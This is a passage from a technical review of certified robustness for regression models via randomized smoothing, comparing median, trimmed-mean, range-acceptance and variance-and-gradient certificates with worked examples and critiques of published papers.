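The true percentiles are unknown, but sorting a sample of outputs gives reliable limits on them. For a radius r and failure probability α, the procedure is:

1. Compute p = Φ(r/σ).
2. Run f on n noisy copies and sort the outputs so that K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ.
3. Find the smallest rank q for which P( Binomial(n, p) ≤ q − 1 ) ≥ 1 − α/2.
4. Use K_q as the upper limit and the output of rank n + 1 − q as the lower limit.

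The upper limit K_q is too low only if at least q outputs fall below the true percentile. Each output does so with probability at most p, so the choice of q keeps the chance of this error at or below α/2. The lower limit has the same chance of error, so both are correct with probability at least 1 − α. The argument makes no assumption about the range, variance or shape of the output distribution. (Chiang and colleagues print the binomial sum from 1 to q instead of from 0 to q − 1, which would put the upper limit about one rank too low. With thousands of samples this hardly matters.)

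For the nearly linear regressor with r = 0.25, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the upper limit is roughly the 8,530th output instead of the 8,413th, which raises it from 52 to about 52.1. Keeping the median between 48 and 52 requires a slightly smaller radius of about 0.22 with 2,000 samples, 0.24 with 10,000 and 0.246 with 100,000.

When the user fixes a limit such as 52 in advance, K_q is at most 52 exactly when at least q outputs are at most 52. The procedure then amounts to counting the outputs at or below the limit and applying a Clopper–Pearson bound, as CERTIFY does with votes. The user can therefore use one sample to search for the largest certifiable r without increasing the failure probability. If the accepted range depends on the median at x, the user should estimate that median from a separate set of noisy copies.

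The sample size also limits the radius, as it does for classifiers. The upper limit cannot be above the largest sampled output, so p must not exceed (α/2)^(1/n). With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.17σ, or 0.79 here, even if all the outputs are identical.

### What happens at a step

Median smoothing fails on a regressor that returns 0 on one side of a plane and 100 on the other. At a point on the plane, half of the noisy outputs are 0 and half are 100. The slightest perturbation towards either side gives that side the majority, so the median jumps to 0 or to 100. For any radius r above zero, the certificate's lower percentile is 0 and its upper percentile is 100, so no tolerance below 100 has a positive certified radius at that point.

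A tighter proof would not help, because the median is that unstable. At any point off the plane, most noisy copies fall on the same side as the point itself, so the median equals f(x) and the smoothed model has the same step as the base model, however much noise is added. The median also equals f(x) for every function that varies along only one direction and never falls along it, which is why the certificate was exact for the linear regressor.

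The mean does smooth the step. At a signed distance s from the plane it equals 100 · Φ(s/σ), which passes gradually through 50 at the plane. With σ = 0.25, it stays between 40 and 60 for perturbations of norm up to

σ · Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.25 × 0.253 ≈ 0.063,

and the certificate for the mean gives exactly this radius, since the step is the worst case it was built for.

Further from the plane, the comparison reverses. These are the certified radii for a tolerance of 10:

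| Distance of x from the step | Radius for the median | Radius for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The median is worse only within about 0.063 of the step. The mean also loses accuracy in exchange for stability. At a distance of 0.1 on the upper side, it returns 66, while f returns 100.

The same difficulty arises when the noisy outputs form two clusters, even if there is no visible step at x. If 55% of the outputs are near 20 and 45% are near 80, the median is near 20, but its certified upper bound jumps to near 80 once r exceeds σΦ⁻¹(0.55), which is 0.03 at σ = 0.25. A classifier has the same certified radius when the vote is 55 to 45. If f returns only 0 or 1, the median is the majority vote and the two certificates are identical.

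A steep but continuous function can also favour the mean. Near the middle of an output range from l to u, the certificate for the mean allows the smoothed output to change by up to 0.4(u − l)/σ per unit of distance, which is 160 for a range of 0 to 100 and σ = 0.25. If f is linear, the certificate for the median uses its actual slope, so the median gives the larger radius whenever that slope is below 160, as it is for the nearly linear regressor, whose slope is 8.

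I would therefore use the median for regressors whose outputs change gradually, especially if they occasionally return extreme values or have a wide or unknown range. I would use the mean for regressors whose outputs jump near typical inputs, provided the range is narrow and a value halfway between two answers is acceptable. Either can drift from f(x), and for the slightly curved regressor whose mean moved from 50 to 51.9 under noise, the median moves just as far.

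### Image quality and watermarks

Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detection, and researchers have also used it on networks that rate image quality. An attacker can raise such a rating without improving the image. In *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues explain that smoothing such a network directly makes its scores vary less between images and correlate less with human ratings. They put a small denoiser between the noise and the network, and trained it partly so that the network's scores would rank images in the same order as people do. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, they report better correlations than earlier median smoothing at comparable guarantees. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds the noise to the features a network extracts from the image instead of to the pixels. The median bound then covers changes to the features, so a guarantee for the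 image also requires a limit on how much an attacker can change the features by changing the image.

A more unusual application protects the watermarks that companies hide in AI-generated images. A decoder network reads each watermark as a string of bits. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, used 30 bits and counted an image as AI-generated if at least 25 of the decoded bits (83%) matched. An attacker may try to remove the watermark from a generated image or forge it in a real photograph.

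One method for certifying image watermarks treats the share of matching bits as the output of a regressor and takes its median over 10,000 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.1. The watermark in a generated image is safe from removal within radius r if the percentile Φ(−r/σ) of the matching shares is at least 0.83. A photograph is safe from forgery within that radius if the percentile Φ(r/σ) is below 0.83.

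In their experiments, this gave lower certified error rates than a majority vote on each bit, and they attribute the difference to correlations between the bits. Suppose every noisy copy gets 27 of the 30 bits right, but the three errors fall on different bits each time, so that each bit is correct on 90% of copies. Separate votes certify each bit only to a radius of 1.28σ, or 0.128, and guarantee no correct bits beyond that radius. The share of matching bits is 0.9 on every copy, so the lower limit on its median stays at 0.9.

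The certified perturbations are small. At this noise level, 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 0.32. Spread evenly over a 128 × 128 colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by less than half a brightness level. The smoothed detector also withstood much larger changes when Jiang and colleagues compressed watermarked images as JPEG files, with quality settings from 99 down to 20. The smoothed detector missed almost none of these images, while the unsmoothed detector missed up to 25%. These results come from only one kind of attack, and the certificate does not guarantee them.

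Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, protect a network's watermark from removal. The owner trains the network to give odd labels to a secret set of trigger images, so that a stolen copy can be identified. The function f takes the network's parameters as input and returns its accuracy on the trigger images. The owner adds noise to the parameters and takes the median accuracy. Only a lower limit on this median matters, because a thief wants to reduce the accuracy.

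For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, the median accuracy on the trigger images is guaranteed to stay at or above 51% if the thief changes the parameters by an ℓ2 norm of up to 1, but the guarantee falls to 5% at 1.2. Training and smoothing with σ = 1.2 raises these figures to 98% and 74%, and lowers ordinary test accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%. A thief can easily move the parameters outside the certified ball by training the stolen network further. Even at a low learning rate, one pass over the data moved them by about 2.9. The watermark still survived 50 passes of such training in Bansal and colleagues' tests. Another attack removed it completely by training a copy to imitate the original while penalising large parameters.

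## Certifying that outputs stay in an accepted range

*RS-Reg*, a 2024 preprint by Rekavandi and colleagues that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, certifies how often a single noisy output will be acceptable. It gives the probabilistic guarantee described earlier: under every perturbation of norm up to r, one run of f on a noisy copy returns a value in the accepted range with probability at least P. The percentile bounds do not give this guarantee, because they limit only how far the median of many noisy outputs can move.

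### One noisy output

Acceptance is a yes-or-no question, so it can play the part that a class played before. Let pA now be the probability that f returns an accepted value on a noisy copy of the clean input x. The certified radius is

r = σ ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P) ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Define a classifier that returns "accepted" where f's output is in the range and "rejected" elsewhere. On noisy copies of x it returns "accepted" with probability pA.
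2. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, the classifier that loses the most acceptance under a perturbation δ is a half-space. The acceptance probability at x + δ is therefore at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).
3. Require this to be at least P and solve for ‖δ‖₂.

The same radius formula applies to a classifier when the winning class's share of the vote must stay above a threshold p₀, with p₀ in place of P. When P = 0.5, the second term, Φ⁻¹(P), is zero, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), as for an ordinary two-class vote.

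The accepted set can have any shape, because the proof uses only the probability that the output falls in it. For a compass heading, the user could accept everything within 5° of north, which is two separate intervals on a scale from 0° to 360°. For a regressor with several outputs, Rekavandi and colleagues compute a radius for each output and take the smallest. Each output then stays in its own range with probability at least P, but the probability that all of them do so at once may be lower. With three outputs and P = 0.8, it could be as low as 0.4.

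For the nearly linear regressor at σ = 0.25 and the range 48 to 52, pA is 0.683, so P = 0.8 gives no certificate. P = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.25 × 0.475 ≈ 0.12.

The true radius for P = 0.5 is 0.23, about twice as large. The worst classifier in the proof puts all its rejected outputs on the side the attacker moves towards. The nearly linear regressor has half of its rejected outputs on each side, so a perturbation that produces more outputs above 52 also produces fewer below 48.

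Rekavandi and colleagues suggest reducing the noise when pA is too low. At σ = 0.1, the outputs here have a standard deviation of only 0.8, pA rises to 0.988, and P = 0.8 gives a radius of 0.14. The sampling ceiling is proportional to σ, which limits how much reducing the noise can help.

### Acceptance is not confidence

Because the user bounds pA from a sample, as CERTIFY does, the certificate involves two probabilities. The sample may be unrepresentative, which makes the certificate false with probability at most α. If the certificate is true, the output of each later query falls in the accepted range with probability at least P. With α = 0.001 and P = 0.8, at most one certificate in a thousand is false on average, but up to 20% of the outputs may fall outside the range even when the certificate is true.

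Taking more samples makes α smaller but does not change those 20%. To reduce them, the user has to accept a smaller radius or combine several outputs.

The guarantee also assumes the attacker picks the perturbation before the system draws the noise. An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly gets a fresh draw each time. At P = 0.8, the chance that ten independent outputs are all acceptable may be only 11%.

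### Averaging the outputs

Averaging noisy outputs can push the acceptance probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose the system averages 100 noisy outputs of the nearly linear regressor at σ = 0.25. At a perturbation of norm 0.2 in the steepest direction, the outputs centre on 51.6. A single output is acceptable 54% of the time, and the average is acceptable 98% of the time. At norm 0.3, the outputs centre on 52.4, and the probabilities fall to 41% for a single output and 2% for the average.

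The asymptotic theorem in *RS-Reg* describes this effect for large samples but, as mentioned earlier, gives no radius.

The next theorem does give one, by assuming that every output lies between known limits l and u. Suppose the accepted outputs have an average of m and the accepted range ends at b. In the worst case every rejected output equals u. The overall average then stays at or below b as long as the share of rejected outputs is at most

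(b − m) / (u − m).

A similar ratio applies at the lower end, and the smaller of the two ratios is used. The printed condition for choosing between them has a sign reversed, so taken literally it always selects the upper end. The number of rejected outputs follows a binomial distribution, so one can calculate the probability with which a single output must be acceptable for the average to be acceptable with probability P. This value then replaces P in the radius formula.

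For outputs between 0 and 100 and an accepted range of 48 to 52, the average tolerates a rejected share of 2/50, or 4%. With 10,000 outputs and P = 0.8, single outputs must be acceptable with probability 0.962. The theorem therefore requires a higher probability for single outputs than the user required for the average, even though averaging helps here. At σ = 0.25 there is no certificate. At σ = 0.1 the certified radius is 0.047, which is better than the 0.005 from the bound on the mean described earlier, but far below the true radius of 0.25.

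Even the radius of 0.047 assumes that m is exactly 50. The theorem assumes that the average of the accepted outputs at the attacked input stays within a chosen distance of f(x). Rekavandi and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may look strange, but defend it for narrow, symmetric ranges and large samples. The actual distance depends on the unknown perturbation, so we cannot confirm the assumption from outputs at x. For the nearly linear regressor, the distance reaches 0.34 within the radius of 0.047, and allowing for that lowers the radius to 0.039. We can calculate this only because we know the regressor.

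### A wider range for the average

The third result drops this assumption and also holds for finite samples. It places all accepted outputs at the edge of the accepted range, and a single rejected output could then push the average out. To make room, the user accepts a wider range for the average than for single outputs. Rekavandi and colleagues call this a discounted certificate. A discount factor β moves each limit outwards by β times its distance from f(x), and the average can then tolerate a rejected share of

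β (b − f(x)) / (u − b),

or the equivalent at the lower end if that is smaller. With β = 2, the range of 48 to 52 becomes 44 to 56, and the average tolerates 4/48 = 8.3% rejected outputs. Single outputs still have to be in the narrow range with probability of about 0.92, so at σ = 0.25 there is again no certificate.

But a user who accepts outputs from 44 to 56 does not need the average. Single outputs of the nearly linear regressor fall in that range with probability 0.997, and the basic formula gives them a radius of 0.49 at P = 0.8. A discounted radius should therefore be compared with other radii for the wider range.

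A user who cannot widen the accepted range can keep it for the average and use a narrower range to estimate pA. Rekavandi and colleagues also propose this, and note that the certified radius may then be smaller than the radius for single outputs.

### A test surface and a courtyard

*RS-Reg* tests these results on the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 10 sin(2x₁) + (x₂ − 2)² + 15

at 25 grid points, with σ = 0.23, P = 0.8, outputs limited to 0 to 35, and an accepted deviation of 6 either side. Rekavandi and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and used the estimated pA directly, without a confidence bound.

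The radii for single outputs were larger where the function is flatter, and the measured acceptance probability exceeded 0.8 at every point, though only slightly at some. The bounded-output theorem, with m set equal to f(x), gave slightly larger radii. The gain was small because, at these 25 points, the theorem lowers the required acceptance probability of single outputs only from 0.8 to between 0.68 and 0.79.

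The discounted certificates gave the largest radii, at β = 1.5 and β = 2. But β = 2 widens a deviation of 6 to 18, which makes the widened range 36 wide. The outputs span only 35, so this range cannot fit between the output limits, as the theorem requires. The large radii at β = 2 come from accepting nearly any average and are not evidence that averaging made the function more stable.

The other test was on camera re-localisation, which means working out from a single image where the camera stood. Rekavandi and colleagues used an existing system, DSAC*, on 120 of the 760 test images of Great Court, an outdoor scene in the Cambridge Landmarks dataset. They accepted deviations of up to 5 m in each position coordinate, set the output limits to −15 m and 85 m, and chose P = 0.8 and β = 2. They estimated pA from 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.025 or 0.05, and averaged ten outputs for each prediction.

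Their score, the certified error, is the distance between the predicted and true positions, plus a penalty of 1.5 m if the perturbation exceeds the image's certified radius. More noise increased both the error and the radius. Averaging reduced the error but improved the radii less than the single-output certificate did. Rekavandi and colleagues attribute this smaller improvement to the wide output limits. Their formula supports this explanation, because in large samples averaging relaxes the requirement of 0.8 only if it allows more than 20% of outputs to be rejected. With these limits, that happens only when the predicted coordinate lies between 30 m and 40 m.

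The error under attack can exceed the certified error, because a certified image may have outputs 5 m from the centre of the accepted range (15 m for the discounted average), yet the penalty for having no certificate is only 1.5 m. Each bound on pA also holds with only 75% confidence, compared with the usual 99.9% for classifiers.

The perturbations tested had norms of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 0.1 spread evenly over a 480 × 854 colour image changes each value by about a fortieth of one brightness level.

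### Trimming both ends

In their α-smoothing paper (NeurIPS 2024), Rekavandi and colleagues avoid the need for output limits by removing extreme values. They sort n noisy outputs, discard a fraction t from each end and average the rest. This gives the ordinary mean when t = 0 and approaches the median as t approaches one half.

For the proof, suppose at most tn of the n outputs lie outside the accepted range (tn rounded to a whole number). Trimming removes all of them, even if they all lie on the same side. The remaining values lie in the range, so their average does too. This last step requires a range without gaps, so it would not work for the compass heading above. If more than tn outputs lie outside the range, we assume the result is unacceptable, because without limits on the outputs, a single remaining value could move the average out of the range.

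If single outputs at the attacked input are acceptable with probability q, the trimmed mean is therefore acceptable with probability at least

Pr( Binomial(n, 1 − q) ≤ tn ).

To certify the trimmed mean for a chosen P, one finds the value q* at which this expression equals P. The radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q*)). The theorem holds for any n and any output range. For attacks bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, Rekavandi and colleagues divide the radius by √d, as usual.

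If each of 50 outputs is acceptable with probability 0.9, the guaranteed probability without trimming is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, because every output would have to be acceptable. Trimming 15% of the outputs at each end raises it to 94%, and trimming 20% raises it to 99%.

Trimming relaxes the requirement on single outputs only if t is large enough. For P = 0.8 and n = 10, removing two outputs at each end requires q* = 0.84, which is stricter than 0.8. Removing three lowers q* to 0.76, and removing four lowers it to 0.67. As n grows, q* approaches 1 − t for any P, so its limit cannot be below one half.

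### Testing each side separately

At σ = 0.25, α-smoothing in the limit of the median gives the nearly linear regressor a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.683) = 0.12. The percentile bound gives 0.25 for the same median and the same range. Rekavandi and colleagues do not make this comparison, but a short calculation explains the difference.

The acceptance test puts outputs above 52 and below 48 into a single rejected class, which has probability 0.317 at x. At a perturbation of norm 0.25, the worst half-space raises this probability to 0.70. A proof that counts only rejected outputs therefore fails, because in that case most outputs are outside the range.

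However, the median leaves the range only if at least half of the outputs are on the same side of it. If 35% are above 52, 35% below 48 and 30% in between, most outputs are unacceptable but the median is still between 48 and 52. The percentile bound uses this. It asks two separate questions:

- Are more than half of the outputs at most 52?
- Are more than half of the outputs at least 48?

At x, a single output is above the lower limit of the range with probability 0.841, and below the upper limit with the same probability. Since 0.841 = Φ(1), each probability is still at least Φ(1 − ‖δ‖₂/σ) after a perturbation δ, which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σ = 0.25. The worst-case regressor may differ between the two limits, but the median stays in the range as long as both probabilities are above one half.

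The same idea improves the certificate for trimmed means. If at most tn outputs are above 52, trimming removes them all and the average cannot exceed 52, however many outputs lie below 48. The lower limit works in the same way. To get P = 0.8 overall, we can allow each side a failure probability of 0.1. For the nearly linear regressor with n = 10,000 and known probabilities, the radii are:

| Trimming fraction t | Required q* | Radius with one rejected class | Radius with each side tested separately |
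|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.803 | none | 0.035 |
| 0.35 | 0.654 | 0.020 | 0.150 |
| 0.45 | 0.554 | 0.085 | 0.215 |
| 0.49 | 0.514 | 0.110 | 0.240 |

The true radius is about 0.25 in every row, because the noisy outputs are symmetric and trimming doesn't move their centre. The certified radii increase down the table only because the proof's lower bound gets closer to the true radius. In 2026, Zhang and Frank compared t = 0.35 with t = 0.49 on three synthetic functions and found that 0.49 was better on all three.

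For the exact median, testing the two sides separately never gives a smaller radius than testing acceptance, apart from a small reduction from estimating two probabilities instead of one. The two methods agree when all rejected outputs lie on one side. For single outputs, it is better to bound the total probability of rejection, because an output is unacceptable whichever side it misses on. Adding separate bounds for the two sides can give a smaller radius. At P = 0.5, each side could then have at most 25% of the outputs, and the radius would be 0.08 instead of 0.12.

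### Results for α-smoothing

The synthetic test in the α-smoothing paper uses a similar surface, 10 sin(2x₁) + 2(x₂ − 2)³, with σ = 0.15, P = 0.8 and an accepted deviation of 6. The certified radii grew with t, as the formula implies. Rekavandi and colleagues checked them by drawing random perturbations within the certified radius at 25 points and measuring how often the output was acceptable. With t = 0.35, it was acceptable almost every time. This result is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because random perturbations are much milder than the worst ones.

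Each trimmed mean in this check used only five outputs. At t = 0.35, the number trimmed from each end rounds to two, which leaves only the middle output, so the smoothed model returned the sample median.

The camera experiments cover three scenes:

| Scene | Images | Accepted deviation | P | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.08 |
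| St Mary's Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Rekavandi and colleagues again used DSAC*, the same certified error and 75% confidence. They estimated pA from 100 noisy copies and made each prediction from ten. They set t = 0.35, which would remove 3.5 of the ten outputs at each end. If this rounds up to 4, the prediction is the average of the middle two outputs, which is again the sample median.

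In all three scenes, the trimmed mean had a lower certified median error than single outputs at every perturbation size. On Great Court, the results were close to those for averaging in *RS-Reg*, which required a range three times as wide. This is an improvement, although the earlier test covered only 120 of the images. Some images got no certificate, including every image whose predicted position was off the camera's path. Rekavandi and colleagues point to poor lighting, awkward viewpoints and obstructed views in such images.

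The small samples and the low confidence level strongly affect the radii. Suppose all 100 noisy copies of a Great Court image give acceptable outputs. At 75% confidence, the lower bound on pA is 0.986, and a trimmed mean that discards four outputs at each end has a radius of 0.088. At 99.9% confidence, the bound falls to 0.933 and the radius to 0.053.

On 50 Great Court images, Rekavandi and colleagues also varied one setting at a time. Increasing the number of outputs per prediction from ten to 20 or 30 made little difference. Using more samples to estimate pA gave larger radii, and a higher confidence level gave smaller ones. Light trimming (t = 0.15) gave a slightly lower median error under small perturbations, since more outputs contribute to the average. Heavier trimming gave larger radii and a lower mean error throughout, because it removed more outliers.

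### What median smoothing had already done

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues defined percentile smoothing for any function from inputs to real numbers, with a bound that holds without limits on the output. Two claims that such work did not exist are therefore wrong as worded. In the 2025 abstract of *RS-Reg*, Rekavandi and colleagues write that smoothing "has not been extended to a general form of regression", and the α-smoothing abstract claims that nobody had used randomised smoothing to certify deep regression networks with continuous, unbounded outputs.

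*RS-Reg* calls Chiang and colleagues' work the most closely related study, but different in theory, approach and context. The α-smoothing paper describes their method as relying on rescaled classifier outputs, which would restrict the kinds of model it covers. Chiang and colleagues do use rescaling, but in a bound for the mean that they present as too loose before replacing the mean with the median. The misreading persisted in 2026, when Zhang and Frank wrote that Chiang and colleagues discretise the output space and credited Rekavandi and colleagues with the first direct smoothing frameworks for continuous regression.

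The radius formula for single outputs was also essentially known, since it is the existing bound on Gaussian averages with P as the threshold. Using it to guarantee how often a regressor's output is acceptable seems to be new, as does the camera benchmark.

α-smoothing also covers something that the percentile bound leaves out. The percentile bound applies to the exact median at the attacked input, but a deployed system computes its answer from a finite number of fresh outputs, perhaps only ten. The binomial calculation includes that sampling error, and it works just as well with separate tests for the two sides. For the nearly linear regressor with ten outputs, four trimmed at each end and P = 0.8, the published certificate gives a radius of 0.007 and separate tests give 0.095.

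## Certificates from the variance and gradient of the smoothed regressor

The range-based certificates of Rekavandi and colleagues only count the outputs that fall within an acceptable range, so an output just outside the range is treated the same as one far outside it. Zhang and Frank's method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the outputs' numerical values. It bounds how far g(x), the average of the noisy outputs, can move from its value at the clean input, whereas the earlier certificates centre their range on f(x).

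Centring on the smoothed prediction was not new. Chiang and colleagues' percentile limits already surround the smoothed median, and Jiang and colleagues describe smoothed regression in general as guaranteeing "a similar response" under bounded perturbations. The advance is a useful bound for the mean, which previously had only the loose one based on the declared output range. It needs two measurements at x:

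- V, the variance of f's outputs on noisy copies of x
- G, the length of the gradient of g at x, or how fast the average rises in its steepest direction

For the nearly linear regressor, V = 4 and G = 8.

### The worst function with a given variance

Let w(z) be the density at z of the noisy copies of x + δ, divided by the density of the noisy copies of x, minus 1. Reweighting the noisy copies of x by this ratio gives the average at x + δ, so

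g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[ f(x + η) · w(x + η) ].

Since w averages to zero over the noise, the right side is the covariance of f and w. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and for Gaussian noise the variance of w is e^(‖δ‖₂²/σ²) − 1. Therefore

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √V · √( e^(‖δ‖₂²/σ²) − 1 ).

Setting the right side equal to the tolerance τ and solving for the norm gives the certified radius

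r = σ √( ln(1 + τ²/V) ).

Zhang and Frank reach the same formula by searching over all functions with variance V for the one whose average moves furthest. This function is f*(z) = g(x) + k·w(z), with k chosen so that the variance is V. It is an exponential curve that rises in the direction of the attack, whereas the worst case in classification was a step at a flat boundary.

For the nearly linear regressor at σ = 0.25 and τ = 2, the radius is 0.25 × √(ln 2) ≈ 0.208. The true radius is 0.25, and the certificate based on the declared range of 0 to 100 gives only 0.0125. The worst function with the same variance never falls below 48, but it reaches about 55 at two standard deviations of the noise and 65 at three. A perturbation of norm 0.208 moves its average from 50 to exactly 52.

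*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) had already used variance to certify classifiers. It averages a network's class scores over the noise and takes the worst case over all functions whose mean is at least the measured mean and whose variance is at most the measured variance.

### Separating the linear part

The variance does not distinguish an f that rises steadily in one direction from an f that fluctuates in thousands of directions. The gradient of the average does, and estimating it does not require differentiating f, because

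∇g(x) = E[ f(x + η) · η ] / σ².

We can write each noisy output as the average g(x), plus a linear part ∇g(x)·η, plus a remainder. The linear part has variance σ²G² and is uncorrelated with the remainder, so the remainder has variance V − σ²G². This difference is never negative, and it is zero only if f is linear.

A perturbation of norm r moves the average of the linear part by at most rG. For the remainder we can repeat the covariance argument with a smaller factor. The remainder is uncorrelated with every linear function of the noise, so the linear part of w, which accounts for r²/σ² of its variance, contributes nothing. Adding the two contributions gives the bound

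|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √(V − σ²G²) · √( e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ² ) + rG.

The first term depends only on the length of δ, and the second is largest when δ points along the gradient. The certificate therefore needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate than the full gradient.

There is no simple formula for r, but the bound increases with r, so bisection can find it. Bisection starts with an interval from zero to some large radius, evaluates the bound at the midpoint, keeps the upper half if the bound is below τ and the lower half otherwise, and repeats.

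For the nearly linear regressor, σ²G² = 0.0625 × 64 = 4, which is all of V. The first term vanishes and the radius is 2/8 = 0.25, the true value. The next table keeps V = 4 and σ = 0.25 but changes the slope:

| Measured slope G | Radius for τ = 2 | Radius for τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured (variance alone) | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.268 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.042 |
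| 8 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

Measuring the slope helps most when it is small and the tolerance is tight. For small r, the first term grows as r², while the variance-only bound grows as r. If G is small, a small perturbation hardly changes the average, even when individual outputs vary widely.

The percentile bound for the median cannot use this information. If the outputs are normally distributed with variance 4, it gives 0.25 and 0.025 whatever the slope is. But for radii of several σ, the exponential in the gradient certificate grows very quickly, so the percentile bound can be better.

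The radius for τ = 2 falls and then rises as G increases. The worst-case function given the variance alone has a slope of about 6.7 at x, so a higher or lower measured slope rules it out.

### Outputs with known limits

If the outputs of f must stay within a known range, the worst function cannot follow the exponential indefinitely. Zhang and Frank therefore give a second version that also uses the output limits and the mean g(x). The mean matters because it determines how far the outputs can lie above and below it.

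This search over functions of thousands of variables reduces to a search over functions of one variable. Averaging any permitted f over all directions perpendicular to the gradient leaves a function of the position along the gradient. The averaging preserves the mean and the slope, keeps the values within the limits and cannot increase the variance. Zhang and Frank also prove that the worst perturbation lies along the gradient, because any other direction would use up part of the variance without moving the average further.

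The worst function in one variable is again the density ratio combined with a straight line, but now clipped to the output limits. A numerical solver finds the three coefficients that match the mean, variance and slope, and bisection then finds r.

For the nearly linear regressor, the limits barely matter, because the variance-only worst function reaches 100 only at 4.3 standard deviations of the noise. They matter more when V is large. If V is as large as the range allows, the variance adds no information and the worst function is again the step between the two limits.

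### Estimating V and G from samples

Both estimators are U-statistics, which average a function over all pairs of samples. For the variance, the function is half the squared difference of two outputs, and the result is the ordinary sample variance. For G², the function is the dot product of the vectors f(x + η)·η/σ² from two different noisy copies. Using two copies avoids the upward bias that comes from squaring a single noisy estimate.

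The certificate uses the upper end of a confidence interval for V and the least favourable value of G in its own confidence interval. Both intervals rely on the estimates being approximately normal in large samples. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that the intervals are therefore not guaranteed to be valid at any finite sample size, unlike the binomial bounds behind CERTIFY and the percentile limits. On one digit image, the certified radius they computed from 10,000 samples was within 5% of the value from 50,000.

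Without output limits, the large-sample intervals can fail badly. For the earlier regressor, which adds 350 million to its output beyond a plane six standard deviations away, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one of the huge outputs. In almost every run, the estimated variance is therefore about 4 instead of more than 100 million, and for a tolerance of 2 the certificate allows a perturbation that moves the average by about 40.

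Estimation also removes much of the gain from using the gradient. With α = 0.001 and estimates that happen to equal the true values, the certified radius for the nearly linear regressor is 0.207 with 10,000 samples, 0.220 with 100,000 and 0.230 with a million. Using percentiles instead gives 0.24 with 10,000 samples. The exact radius of 0.25 requires V − σ²G² to be zero, but the two confidence intervals allow a remainder whose standard deviation shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size.

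Even these figures require subtracting the average output before multiplying by the noise, a step missing from Zhang and Frank's printed formula. Adding a constant to f leaves the gradient unchanged but makes its estimate less precise. With outputs near 50 and 10,000 samples, the standard error of G² is at least 32 for a true value of 64, compared with about 2 after the subtraction. Without the subtraction, the interval therefore includes the worst possible slope, and using the gradient doesn't increase the variance-only radius.

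One of their checks appears to have this problem. For a face photograph at σ = 0.06, they give reference values of V = 0.971 and G² = 768.73, from 10,000 samples. These values cannot both be correct, because they make σ²G² equal to 2.77, almost three times V. With predicted ages near 28 and 12,288 pixel values, the printed formula gives G² a standard error of about 3,500. The reference radius of 0.1088 is what the variance-only formula gives for their tolerance of 5 years.

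### Three synthetic functions

The first experiments used functions of two variables, so that a numerical search could find the true radius. The quadratic function is ‖z‖₂², the slice is zero when the first coordinate is negative and equals that coordinate otherwise, and the sandwich is the slice capped at 1. Zhang and Frank certified ten random points per function with 5,000 samples each. For each method they chose the best of three noise levels (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5). For α-smoothing they also chose the best trimming fraction.

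| Function | Tolerance | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.073 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Slice | 0.2 | 0.351 | 0.233 |
| Slice | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.489 |
| Sandwich | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.102 |
| Sandwich | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.186 |

No certified radius exceeded the true radius, and the new certificate had the larger mean radius in every row. But the best trimming fraction for α-smoothing was 0.49, which makes the trimmed mean nearly a median. The natural baseline is therefore the percentile bound, and neither the main text nor the appendices include a comparison with it.

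The slice and the sandwich never decrease as the first coordinate increases, so the percentile bound is exact for them and we can calculate its radius. Where the first coordinate is positive, the median changes by τ at distance τ, and where it is negative, the input must also cross the flat part before the median changes by τ. Over the square from which the test points were drawn, the radius averages 0.45 for a tolerance of 0.2 and 0.75 for a tolerance of 0.5, though sampling would reduce these slightly. Both averages are higher than the new certificate's in all four rows, although the ten random test points may not be typical of the square.

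### Rotated digits

The main experiment uses the digit-rotation network, which has about 50,000 parameters and a mean error of 4.53° on clean test images. Zhang and Frank certified 100 images, ten per digit, with a tolerance of 10°, 10,000 samples and output limits of ±180°. At the best noise level for each method, the mean certified radius was 0.210 with both variance and gradient, 0.090 with variance alone and 0.120 with α-smoothing. A perturbation of norm 0.210 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about two brightness levels.

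These best results come from very different noise levels. The next table gives the mean radii at each σ, from runs with slightly stricter confidence levels for the two new certificates. The last column inverts the variance-only formula to find the standard deviation of the network's noisy outputs that would produce the mean radius:

| σ | Variance | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing | Implied spread of outputs |
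|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 3° |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 20° |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 55° |
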